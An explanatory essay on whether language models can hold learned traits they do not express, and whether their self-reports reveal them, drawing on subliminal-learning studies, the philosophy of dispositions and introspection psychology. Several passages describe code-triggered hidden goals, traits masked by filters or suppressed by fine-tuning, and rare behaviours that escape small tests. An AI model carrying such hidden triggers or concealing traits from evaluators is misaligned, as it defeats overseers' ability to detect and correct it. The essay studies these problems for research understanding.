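# Traits a language model has learned but does not express, and what its self-reports can show

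## How a model acquires a trait, and three ways of asking about it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text; chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Training gives a model traits, which are lasting tendencies to answer or act in a certain way, such as favouring owls or choosing the riskier of two bets. Developers add some traits on purpose. Others come from the training data, possibly without anyone noticing. An easy way to look for a trait is to ask the model about its favourites, its habits, or what it would do in some situation. The model's statements about itself are called self-reports. Researchers don't yet know how well these reflect what training changed, because a model's answers can omit a trait it has or describe one it lacks.

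### From probabilities to an answer

At each step a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy case with four candidates to follow the words "So long and thanks for". The network assigns each candidate a score, called a logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then turns the scores *u* into probabilities:

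$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

The resulting probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different runs.

A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable words. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. In the toy case, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and reduces the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most probable word approaches 1.

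Researchers often work with the logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability and measured in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can compute the log-probability of a chosen answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

### Two ways to make a model favour owls

The quick way to give a model a trait is a system prompt, a block of instructions that the program places before everything the user types. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used one that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The prompt changes the text that the model is continuing, and therefore the probabilities of what comes next. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so removing the prompt restores the original model.

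Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Training shows the model a text and adjusts the weights to lower the negative log-probability the model assigns to the actual next words. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen dataset. A developer who wants a model that favours owls could fine-tune it on a few thousand conversations in which the assistant steers towards owls. The tendency is then a lasting trait, because it persists without any instruction.

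Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so many experimenters use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here *s* is a fixed scaling constant, *B* is a tall thin matrix with *r* columns, and *A* is a short wide one with *r* rows, where *r* is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536 (0.4% as many). Amjith and colleagues trained most of their models at rank 8.

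Experimenters also combine prompting and fine-tuning. They give one model, the teacher, a system prompt saying it loves owls, have it generate data, and fine-tune another copy of the model, the student, on that data. In subliminal learning, the student picks up the trait even though the data, which may be plain sequences of numbers, have nothing to do with owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied two small open models and found that fine-tuning on such numbers shifts the student's internal activations in much the same direction as the system prompt shifts the teacher's. Prompting and fine-tuning can therefore have similar effects inside a model, although only fine-tuning permanently changes the weights.

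### Asking the owl model about itself

Suppose someone has fine-tuned a model to favour owls. A tester might ask, "What is your favourite animal?" and get the answer "Owl." This kind of answer, a stated favourite, is short, easy to score, and very common in experiments.

The tester might instead ask how the model tends to behave, and get "I tend to bring up owls." This is a self-description, a general statement about the model's own conduct. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest experimental case. The researchers fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions in which it always took the riskier option, such as a coin-flip for $100 over a certain $50. The questions avoided the word "risk". When later asked to describe its risk tolerance in one word, the model most often answered "Bold", though its fine-tuning had only trained it to pick A or B.

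Self-descriptions are hard to check because phrases like "tend to" don't specify how often something happens. *AgentHabit* (2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. The model picks the option that best describes what it usually does in a given situation, such as when it cannot satisfy all of a user's constraints, and the experimenters compare that choice with what it most often does in actual tasks.

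A self-prediction is a more definite claim, such as "Shown an owl picture and a hawk picture, I would pick the owl." The tester can check it by showing the model the two pictures in a fresh conversation. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) built its experiments on questions of this form, but asked the model to predict a property of its output, such as the second character or whether the output would be an odd or even number. If the questions had asked for the output itself, a model could have answered correctly by simply responding to the prompt inside the question. To predict a property correctly, the model has to do something other than just produce the behaviour.

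A self-prediction can also cover many cases at once. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would abandon a correct answer in each subject when a user pushed back, then compared the predicted rates with the measured ones. In the owl example, the question would be how many of the next hundred bedtime stories will contain an owl.

Most of these questions are about "you", though those in the *AgentHabit* questionnaire are about "the assistant". Betley and colleagues point out that "you" refers to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant character that a chat model normally plays. The same model can write as other characters with other habits, so a self-report is mainly about the assistant.

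Researchers can also look for a trait in a task that involves no questions about the model. Amjith and colleagues took an image generator that uses a language model to read the user's prompt, and replaced that model with a student fine-tuned on an owl-loving teacher's numbers. They left the rest of the generator unchanged and gave it the prompt "A creature of the night." The share of pictures with an owl was 7.9 percentage points higher than with the original model (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 15.2). The interval is wide, but the design is clean because the prompt doesn't mention a favourite or use the word "you", and the student doesn't write a reply. The generator uses only the student's internal encoding of the prompt.

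### Why "owl" is an ambiguous answer

The stated favourite is the hardest of these measures to interpret, though it seems the most direct. Suppose the trait is a raised tendency to mention owls whenever animals come up. A question about the model's favourite animal brings up animals, so the model answers "owl". On this reading, the answer is an instance of the trait, like an owl in a bedtime story the model writes. It is not a report about the model, and it cannot be mistaken because it does not describe anything.

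The same word can also be read as a statement that this model favours owls over other animals, which is true or false depending on what the model does elsewhere. Nothing in the reply settles which reading is right. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a student of a cat-obsessed teacher that answered, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The pun is itself cat-themed behaviour, and it appears in the same reply as the supposed report. "Bold" seems different, because the risk-seeking model had learned to choose gambles, and answering with an adjective does not involve choosing one.

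The ambiguity matters because many researchers use stated favourites to measure the trait itself, not only as reports of it. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the best-known subliminal learning study, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, against 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Blank and colleagues asked each student 50 free-form questions like "What is your favorite animal?" and counted the replies that expressed the trait. Such answers are good evidence that training changed something, but they cannot also show that the model reports its traits accurately, because that would mean checking the answers against themselves. Testing accuracy requires a separate measure of behaviour, like the night-creature pictures.

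The 12% also matters because some models name the right animal or tree without any special training towards it, so a single "owl" is weak evidence. The evidence is the difference between the trained model and a suitable comparison.

Even a large difference does not establish what the student has learned. Amjith and colleagues note that earlier studies of preference transfer used teachers that favour the animal, so the results could not show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. A model that had only become more likely to bring up owls, without preferring them, would also say "owl" more often when asked for a favourite.

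### Twenty times more owls, and none in the sample

Sampling adds a problem that has nothing to do with meaning. Suppose that before fine-tuning the model gives the answer "owl" a probability of 0.001 on the favourite question, and afterwards 0.02. The model has changed twentyfold. A tester now asks the question 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Each reply fails to be "owl" with probability 0.98, so the chance of seeing no owl at all is

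$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

In 50 samples, the tester should expect one owl on average, but more than a third of such tests will show none. The unchanged model would produce no owls in about 95% of tests (0.999 to the power 50). Seeing no owls is therefore only about 2.6 times as likely with the unchanged model as with the changed one, which is weak evidence that the trait is missing. The tester needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one owl from the changed model, and would need nearly 3,000 for the same chance with the unchanged one.

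*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives the general rule that when the probability of a behaviour is well below 1/*n*, a test with *n* samples almost always returns zero. That result cannot show whether the probability is small or vastly smaller. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the expected frequency, which is about one occurrence in 1/μ ordinary runs for an event of probability μ. A change that rarely shows can still be important. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can pass a small trial and still show dangerous behaviour once it handles billions of requests. If a million users put the favourite question to the owl model, about 20,000 would get an owl, compared with about 1,000 for the original model.

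A low temperature can hide the change even more. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing the logits by the temperature is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling. If "owl" has a probability of 0.02 and a single rival answer has the other 0.98, "owl" drops to about 0.0004. At temperature zero, "owl" never appears, however many times the tester asks.

A tester can avoid the chance involved in sampling by reading the model's log-probabilities directly. If the probability of an answer rises from 0.001 to 0.02, its natural logarithm rises from −6.9 to −3.9, a gain of 3 nats. Real students show gains of about this size. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from teachers whose system prompt told them to hate owls. In sampled answers, these students named the owl as their favourite 0% of the time, against 9% for students of owl-loving teachers. Yet across the students whose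 teachers were told to hate owls or the colour crimson, the log-probability of naming the hated thing as a favourite was 1.6 to 3.7 nats higher than in the original model, roughly a fivefold to fortyfold increase in probability.

So the model had changed despite the 0%, though it would be odd to call the change a fondness for owls, given the teacher. A log-probability can show that an answer has become more likely, but not why.

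### Absent, unexpressed, unreported

When a tester asks the model about animals and no owl appears, there are at least three possible explanations.

The trait may be absent, meaning that training did not change the model's tendency to favour owls. It may be unexpressed, meaning that the model has the tendency but the tests used do not bring it out. In the worked example, the tests miss it through bad luck with 50 samples. They could also miss it if the tendency shows only in pictures and the tester asks only for text. Whether a tendency that no test brings out counts as a trait is a question for philosophical theories of dispositions. Finally, the trait may be unreported, meaning that the model puts owls in its stories and pictures, but its answers to questions about its habits omit or deny this.

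Whether a trait counts as unexpressed depends on the tests used, so a better test can make it count as expressed without any change in the model. Whether it counts as unreported likewise depends on the question asked, and a model can report part of a trait. Betley and colleagues trained models to steer users towards one secret word or another depending on a code number in the user's message. A tester who never varied the code would see a model steer towards only one word and would miss that the choice depended on the code. When asked, the models gave a probability of 0.95 to the statement that their behaviour depends in an unusual way on some feature of the message. Comparison models, whose training data paired codes and words at random, gave it 0.75. When shown a code, the trained models could describe the goal that went with it about as well as models trained on a single word, but they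 failed to identify the code when given the word.

If a model's answer doesn't mention owls, the trait could be absent, unexpressed or unreported. Observing the model on other tasks can identify an unreported trait, because owls do appear there. It can't distinguish an absent trait from an unexpressed one, because by definition both look the same on every test in use. A self-report would be most useful here, if a model could describe a tendency that nobody had yet seen it act on. The 0.95 rate, against 0.75 for the comparison models, is slight evidence that this sometimes happens, though 0.75 is itself a high rate of agreeing to something untrue. This leaves open which of the three cases asking can distinguish.

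## Can a system have a trait that it does not express?

A wine glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property of how a thing would behave in certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A model's traits are dispositions too. A model that has a preference for owls still has it between conversations, when it is producing no output, so a model can have a trait that nobody has yet seen. It is harder to say what makes it true that the model has the trait while it is producing nothing.

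### The simple conditional analysis

An obvious proposal is to define a disposition by what would happen:

$$x \text{ is disposed to } M \text{ in } C \iff x \text{ would } M \text{ were } C \text{ to obtain}$$

Here *C* is the stimulus, such as a blow, and *M* is the manifestation, such as breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the philosophers Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this "simple conditional analysis".

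To apply it, someone first has to choose a stimulus *C* and a manifestation *M*, because everyday words don't specify them. In the encyclopedia's example, it is unclear whether splintering counts as a manifestation of fragility, and whether twisting counts as a stimulus. "Favours owls" is even less specific. A model might name an owl when asked for its favourite animal, draw one when asked for a night creature, or pick an owl picture over a hawk picture. Each of these is a separate disposition in the explicit sense, and a model could have one without the others.

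Whether a disposition manifests can also be a matter of chance. *How To Speak of The Colors* (Johnston, 1992) allows for probabilistic dispositions as well as invariable ones. For the owl model, the conditional becomes "if asked, it would answer 'owl' with a certain probability", so a chance run of replies without an owl is consistent with the analysis.

### Finks, masks and antidotes

C. B. Martin (1994), in *Dispositions and Conditionals*, described cases that do refute it. He imagined a device called an electro-fink, attached to a live wire, that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. The untouched wire is live, meaning disposed to conduct when touched, but it would not conduct if touched because the touch would remove the disposition. The conditional is therefore false even though the disposition is present. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live at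 the moment of contact. The wire would then conduct if touched, so the conditional is true even though the untouched wire lacks the disposition.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that a fast circuit breaker can act as a fink, which removes a disposition when something would trigger it. This works if the effect takes some time, as when a current must last long enough to electrocute someone. A language model could have a fink too. Suppose a LoRA correction makes a model favour owls, and the server detaches the correction whenever a message contains the word "favourite". The model would then lose the trait whenever someone asked about its favourite animal.

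Other interference leaves the disposition in place but stops it from working. In Johnston's example, a glass cup breaks when a few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many bonds give way. A packing company puts a support inside the cup to prevent the deformation. The cup would now survive a blow, but it is as fragile as before, and the packing only masks its fragility. Bird (2004) calls such interference an antidote in *Antidotes all the way down?*. Dimercaprol, for example, protects someone who has swallowed arsenic but leaves the arsenic unchanged. A filter that deletes the word "owl" from all of a model's replies would also be a mask, because the computation that favours owls would still run.

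Mimicry produces the opposite error, in which a system seems to have a trait that it lacks. In a story that Lewis tells, a man who hates styrofoam hears a styrofoam dish being struck and tears it apart. The dish breaks, but few would call it fragile. Similarly, an ordinary model whose system prompt tells it to love owls names an owl when asked, without having the trait.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis keeps the conditional but ties it to the thing's internal make-up. A fragile glass has some intrinsic property *B*, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to make it break. He calls *B* the causal basis of the disposition. On his analysis, *x* is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if it has an intrinsic property *B* such that, if *s* occurred and *x* kept *B* for long enough, *s* and *B* would together cause *r*. They must also be a complete cause as far as *x*'s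 own properties go, so part of a basis isn't enough.

This repair deals with finks. The wire was live because it would have conducted if it had stayed connected, and the model with the detachable correction favoured owls because it would have named one if the correction had stayed attached. Masks are harder to deal with, because the packed cup keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and still does not break. The repaired analysis therefore seems to imply that the cup is not fragile. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that Lewis solved the problem of finks but not that of masks.

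Lewis answers by describing the stimulus more exactly. A poison is disposed to kill if swallowed without its antidote, and he suspects that any remaining disagreement is only about how to describe the same facts. Bird replies that nobody can complete the list of antidotes, and that a complete list would give wrong explanations anyway. Suppose a cobra bites a man who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to other poisons but not to cobra venom. He dies because the venom is poisonous. A disposition to kill "in the absence of every antidote to every poison" cannot explain his death, because he had taken one of the antidotes. Defining an owl trait as a tendency to name owls unless something prevents it would raise the same difficulty, since instructions, filters and further training could each prevent it in any number of ways.

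Other philosophers defend the simple analysis by accepting what it implies about a packed glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen both hold that such a glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but not simply when struck. The usual objection is that an identical unpacked glass clearly is disposed to break, and two things with the same intrinsic make-up should have the same dispositions.

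For someone testing a model, much of this dispute is about wording. Both sides agree that the filtered model will produce no owls and that removing the filter will bring them back. They disagree about whether to say that the filtered model "has the trait". A tester can avoid this question by stating the conditions under which the trait appears, but must then specify whether "the model" means the network alone or the whole product, including the filter.

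### When the interference is in the weights

The packing, the sorcerer and the filter are outside the thing they protect. Developers more often suppress a behaviour by further fine-tuning, which puts the interference in the same weights as the trait. Asking a question does not change a model's weights, so this interference is closer to a mask than to a fink.

Bird discusses a human parallel, in which an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin feels provoked. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, his irascibility is finkish, because the drug changes its basis. If he bites his tongue, Bird is inclined to say that he is irascible throughout and that his self-control is an antidote. *Unfinkable dispositions* takes the stricter view that nothing intrinsic to an object can be a fink or antidote to its dispositions. On that view, if further training has stopped a model from naming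 owls, the model is not disposed to name them.

Bird's description fits better when the trait has an identifiable basis. Suppose a developer trains one LoRA correction that produces owls and another that suppresses them, and stores the two corrections separately. Removing the second brings the owls back, which is good evidence that it had suppressed the trait without erasing it. If the developer instead continues training the same matrices, the old basis may be intact, damaged or gone, and the absence of owls isn't enough to tell which.

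### Rats that knew the maze

Psychologists encountered this problem when studying learning. In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with many junctions once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, one never did, and one found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12 the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the three groups' performance over 22 days.

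The late group improved so quickly that these rats had probably learned most of the route before day 11, though their running on day 10 had not shown it. By day 12 they had found food once, and the always-fed group had found it eleven times. A single meal is unlikely to have taught them what the other group took many trials to learn. Tolman and Honzik's never-fed group rules out the explanation that rats improve around the twelfth day regardless of food.

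The experiment is weaker evidence about what causes learning. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, counts it as an error to say that such experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. The unfed rats may have had other rewards, such as getting out of the maze. The kind of exposure may also matter. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored the maze beforehand and others only got used to confinement, and reports that this difference had a significant effect on later learning. But whatever caused the learning, the rats had learned something by day 10 that their behaviour did not yet show.

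Albert Bandura found a similar gap in children. In *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses* (1965), he showed 66 nursery-school children a five-minute film of a man attacking an inflatable doll in four unusual ways. For a third of the children, the film ended with another adult rewarding the man with sweets and praise. For another third, the adult scolded and spanked him, and for the rest, he was neither rewarded nor punished. Each child then spent ten minutes alone with a similar doll and other toys. Children who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the acts. Bandura then offered every child juice and stickers for each act they could reproduce, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The large difference in the playroom was therefore in performance rather than learning, though with only 22 children per group, the study could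 have missed a small difference in what they had learned.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of the language in actual situations. Memory and attention also affect performance, so a slip of the tongue is weak evidence that the speaker doesn't know the grammar.

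In all this work, the evidence for unexpressed learning was that the behaviour appeared later, once Tolman and Honzik added food or Bandura offered stickers. Neither experiment suggests that an animal or a child can learn something that it would not express under any condition. The experiments also show that a good test of a hidden trait must distinguish uncovering the trait from teaching it. If a tester gives a model a little more training and it starts to mention owls, the training may have done either. If the original model got the same training and did not mention owls, that would be evidence that the tested model already had the trait, much as the rats' quick improvement was evidence that they had already learned the maze.

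### Dispositions, stored states and mixed cases

Philosophers disagree about how much having an attitude, such as a belief or a preference, depends on behaviour. On one view, which Mumford describes in *Dispositions* (1998), to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. In Ryle's example from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), to believe the ice is thin is to be prone to skate warily, warn others, agree when someone says so and imagine accidents. Saying "the ice is thin" is only one of the many dispositions on his list.

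Representational accounts treat attitudes such as belief as internal states. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor holds that someone who believes the ice is thin has an inner symbol with that meaning, which the mind uses in the way it uses beliefs. Skating warily is an effect of the belief and evidence for it, so the belief can be present even when all its usual effects are absent. The mind must still use the symbol in the right way, so a stored sentence that no process ever reads would not count as a belief.

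The results of Tolman's rat experiments fit both the representational and the dispositional view. They seem to support the representational view, and many writers credit Tolman with discovering an inner "cognitive map". But a follower of Ryle can say that on day 10 the rats were already disposed to take the short route if there was food at the end of it. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that crediting him with this discovery reads later psychology back into his work, which continued a debate among behaviourists.

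Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) extends Ryle's list with dispositions to feel and think in certain ways. On this account, a person believes something if they match closely enough the whole set of dispositions that people associate with that belief. Matching comes in degrees, so some cases have no yes-or-no answer. Someone who is slowly forgetting an old acquaintance's surname may pick it out of a list but fail to recall it unaided. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, a professor sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is surprised whenever a Black student makes a clever remark. Schwitzgebel calls such people in-between believers, and holds that there is no fact about whether they "really" believe it beyond the facts about their dispositions.

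Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) divides the same cases differently. Visitors who step onto a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon know it will hold them but tremble anyway. Gendler says they believe they are safe but have a contrary *alief*, a linked image, feeling and urge to act that their surroundings trigger. Beliefs change with evidence, while aliefs come from habit and association and can persist despite it. On this view, the professor's argument would express her belief, and her surprise would express an alief.

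Gendler's distinction between alief and belief depends on the avowed belief being the one that responds to reasons, so a model that writes about owls but denies having a favourite animal may not have an owl alief and a contrary belief. Developers can train an assistant to disclaim preferences, so its denial can be as much a product of habit as its writing about owls. The model may then have two conflicting learned tendencies, with no reason to treat either as its considered view. Schwitzgebel's approach is safer because it requires only a description of what the model does in each situation, although the part of his profile that concerns feelings can't simply be applied to a model.

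### Owls in pictures but not in text

A trait may be blocked in one kind of output but expressed in another. For example, a student model might put owls into pictures but never name them. On every account above, such a student has some owl disposition. In Ryle's terms, it has some of the dispositions that make up a preference for owls, and in Schwitzgebel's, it falls between having the preference and lacking it.

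The representational account also predicts that if a single internal state produces the owls in the pictures and something blocks its effect on text, then removing the block will bring owls into the text, and removing the state will take them out of the pictures. Without that evidence, it is only a guess that the effect is blocked, because training may never have changed how the model writes.

The block that keeps a trait out of a model's text can also keep it out of the self-report, because the model describes itself in text. A filter that removes "owl" from stories would also remove it from "I tend to write about owls."

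### Owls only after a code

Suppose a model names an owl only when the message contains one particular eight-digit number. A tester who tries a million of the 100 million possible numbers at random has about a 1% chance of finding the right one. On the simple conditional analysis, the model is still disposed to name an owl, because it would name one if the number appeared. The rarity of the trigger makes the disposition hard to find but doesn't affect whether it exists.

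This makes it too easy for a model to count as having a disposition. Almost any model will say "owl" if told to say "owl", and nobody would call that a preference for owls. Two restrictions help. The trigger should not supply the answer, and the original model should not respond to it in the same way. The eight-digit number satisfies both, but a prompt filled with a hundred replies that express a love of owls might satisfy neither.

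Even then, "favours owls" may be the wrong name for what the model has. Lewis notes that "fragile" seems to require breaking by a certain direct route, which is why the styrofoam dish hardly counts. "Lethal" has no such requirement, since people rightly call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections. A preference seems closer to fragility, because mentioning an owl only after a code looks more like a conditioned response than a fondness. A harmful behaviour is more like the virus, because the harm is the same however odd the route to it.

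### A change that no output can show

Some internal changes make no difference to anything a model produces. Adding the same number *c* to every logit is one, because softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{u_w+c}}{\sum_v e^{u_v+c}} = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

Every probability is exactly what it was, for every input.

Nobody would call a constant added to the logits a trait. LoRA gives a less trivial example of numbers that don't affect the outputs. Its correction to a weight matrix is *sBA*, and training normally begins with *B* at zero. The correction is then zero whatever *A* contains, so the outputs are those of the original model. Suppose someone trains a correction that makes a model express a love of owls, then sets *B* to zero. *A* keeps part of what the training produced, but no prompt can make it affect the outputs. Does the model still have the owl trait?

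Hilary Putnam gives the best argument that a system can have a trait it does not express. In *Brains and Behavior* (1963), he imagined people who feel pain but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, and then others who would not even admit to being in pain. If they are still in pain, a mental state can exist without any disposition to show it. Complete paralysis is a more realistic example that suggests the same point, since a paralysed person doesn't lose her preferences when she loses the ability to express them. On this view, a trait is whatever internal state normally produces the behaviour, and the state remains even if its connection to the output is cut.

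However, the paralysed person has everything needed for the preference except a way to express it. The preference still shapes what she thinks and hopes for, and she would express it if she could move. It is masked in every channel, whereas the model with *B* at zero lacks part of the mechanism itself. Lewis considers nearly the same case, in which a glass has one property that would help cause it to break but lacks a second that is also needed. He concludes that the glass is not fragile, even if a blow would immediately supply the missing property. Nothing in *A* alone makes it about owls either, since the same numbers combined with a different *B* could produce a preference for hawks.

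The second answer is more convincing for traits, which are tendencies to answer or act. If two models give the same probabilities for every possible input, they have the same tendencies. But they may still differ in what they would learn next. With *B* at zero, one step of ordinary gradient descent on new data turns the weight matrix into

$$W'_1 = W - \eta s^2\, G A^{\top} A$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix. For an input vector *x* to that layer, the step changes the result by −*ηs*²*GA*ᵀ(*Ax*). If *Ax* is zero, the step has no effect on that input. A matrix *A* left over from owl training may respond strongly to the inputs that matter for owls, and further training could then bring owls back sooner than it would from a random start. The leftover numbers would amount to a disposition to acquire the trait, as a dead wire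 with an electro-fink attached would become live if touched.

Asking the model could not reveal any of this, because a self-report is an output, and a change that alters no output cannot alter a self-report. The model with *B* at zero is exactly as likely as the original model to say that it favours owls.

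## What would make a self-report evidence about the speaker?

A trait that affects a model's outputs may or may not affect what the model says about itself. A model might say "I favour owls" because of the same tendency that puts owls in its stories. It might also say this because its training text includes people saying they love owls, in which case a model without the tendency could say it too. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about how people know what they think or want. Their answers predict different strengths and weaknesses in a model's self-reports.

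### Looking inward and looking outward

One answer is that people have an inner sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) counts John Locke as an early supporter of this view and quotes David Armstrong's description of a "self-scanning process", which takes mental states as input and produces representations of them. The link between a state and its representation is causal, as in eyesight, so it can fail. Armstrong accepted that a scanner could in principle connect to someone else's mind.

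If a language model had such a scanner, fine-tuning it to favour owls would change its self-reports even though nobody had trained those reports, as long as the scanner covered the part of the model that had changed. If the scanner were damaged, the model would keep the trait but not report it. The model would also have information about itself that outsiders lack. It is less clear why a language model would have a scanner, because training on human text rewards predicting what people wrote, and monitoring its own activations has no obvious use for that.

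Gareth Evans suggested that people often look outward instead. Someone who hears the question "Do you think there will be a third world war?" thinks about armies and treaties, not about her own mind. Philosophers call this the transparency method, because she looks through her belief to the thing it is about. Alex Byrne turns it into a rule of inference:

$$\frac{p}{\text{I believe that } p}$$

Anyone who reasons from *p* to "I believe that *p*" already believes *p*, so the conclusion is true even when *p* is false. A language model could reason this way without a mechanism for inspecting its internal states. To answer "Do you think Paris is in France?", it only has to work out whether Paris is in France.

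The method should also work for the owl model's stated favourite if fine-tuning has changed how the model evaluates owls, because its comparison of owls with hawks would then reflect its training. It doesn't work for habits, because thinking about owls doesn't reveal how often the model writes about them, and thinking about whether gambling is wise doesn't reveal how often it gambles. Several critics doubt that the method works even for desires. Nishi Shah and David Velleman also object that considering a question may create a new belief rather than reveal an existing one. Asking the owl model for a favourite might likewise create a preference it didn't already have.

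Richard Moran defends the transparency method on different grounds. He argues that people could not reason unless they were entitled to assume that their attitudes follow their reasons. A person may therefore find out whether she believes something by asking what the reasons support. This defence suits a belief that someone has thought through, but not a trait like the risk-seeking that Betley and colleagues trained into a model by fine-tuning. If that model weighed the arguments for and against risk, it might conclude that caution is best and still choose gambles. Moran's account therefore gives no reason to trust a model's reports about traits that its reasoning does not control.

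### Expressing a preference or guessing at one

Dorit Bar-On holds that a person who says "I'm in pain" is doing something close to wincing, because the words come directly from the pain, without evidence or an intermediate judgement. Philosophers call such statements avowals. Bar-On thinks an avowal can be true and can express knowledge, unlike a more radical view, sometimes attributed to Ludwig Wittgenstein, on which it is neither true nor false.

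"Owl" could then express a preference without any self-observation, and being a symptom of an obsession with cats would not count against a model's "Purrfect!" But the preference has to produce the word. If a model says "owl" only because many people online love owls, the word looks like an avowal but expresses no preference. The account also covers only some self-reports. A person can avow a wish or a pain, but "I take the riskier bet about 80% of the time" is a claim about frequency, which nobody can express directly in the way a wince expresses pain.

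Peter Carruthers thinks people know their own attitudes by interpretation, using the same "mindreading" system they use on others. The system combines sensory information, including inner speech, with background knowledge. Krista Lawlor, who also defends an interpretive account, describes a woman who finds herself thinking "have another" beside her son's crib. To find out whether this is a real wish or a daydream, the woman imagines holding a newborn, notices that she feels happy, and concludes that she wants another child.

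At the start of a conversation, a language model has almost no behaviour of its own to interpret. If interpretation is its only method, its answer "owl" is a guess, possibly a correct one, from general knowledge about favourite animals or about what AI assistants tend to say. If the model has written ten stories in the conversation, it can look back and notice the owls, but so can anyone else who reads them. The interpretive account therefore predicts that an outsider with the same evidence will describe the model as well as it describes itself, while the inner-sense account predicts that the outsider will do worse. Psychologists have made this comparison with people.

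### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected experiments in which people misreported the causes of their own behaviour. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

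Another experiment comes closer to fine-tuning. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did a word-association task in which, for example, they had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said "Tide", students gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the pairs, though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the words. They knew what they had memorised but not that it had affected their answers.

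People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, leaving out a passage about a baby's messy crib for some of them. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

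Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer questions about what influenced them by judging which causes are plausible. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. The experimenters varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the facts. The experimenters then correlated the women's reports with the true effects and with the observers' guesses.

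| Quality rated | Women's reports and true effects | Women's reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The women were accurate only about intelligence, where common knowledge gives the right answer. Their reports on intelligence correlated .94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated .98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that even a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Each correlation covers just five facts, so the difference between .94 and .98 means little. The close match between the women and the observers on all four qualities is more convincing.

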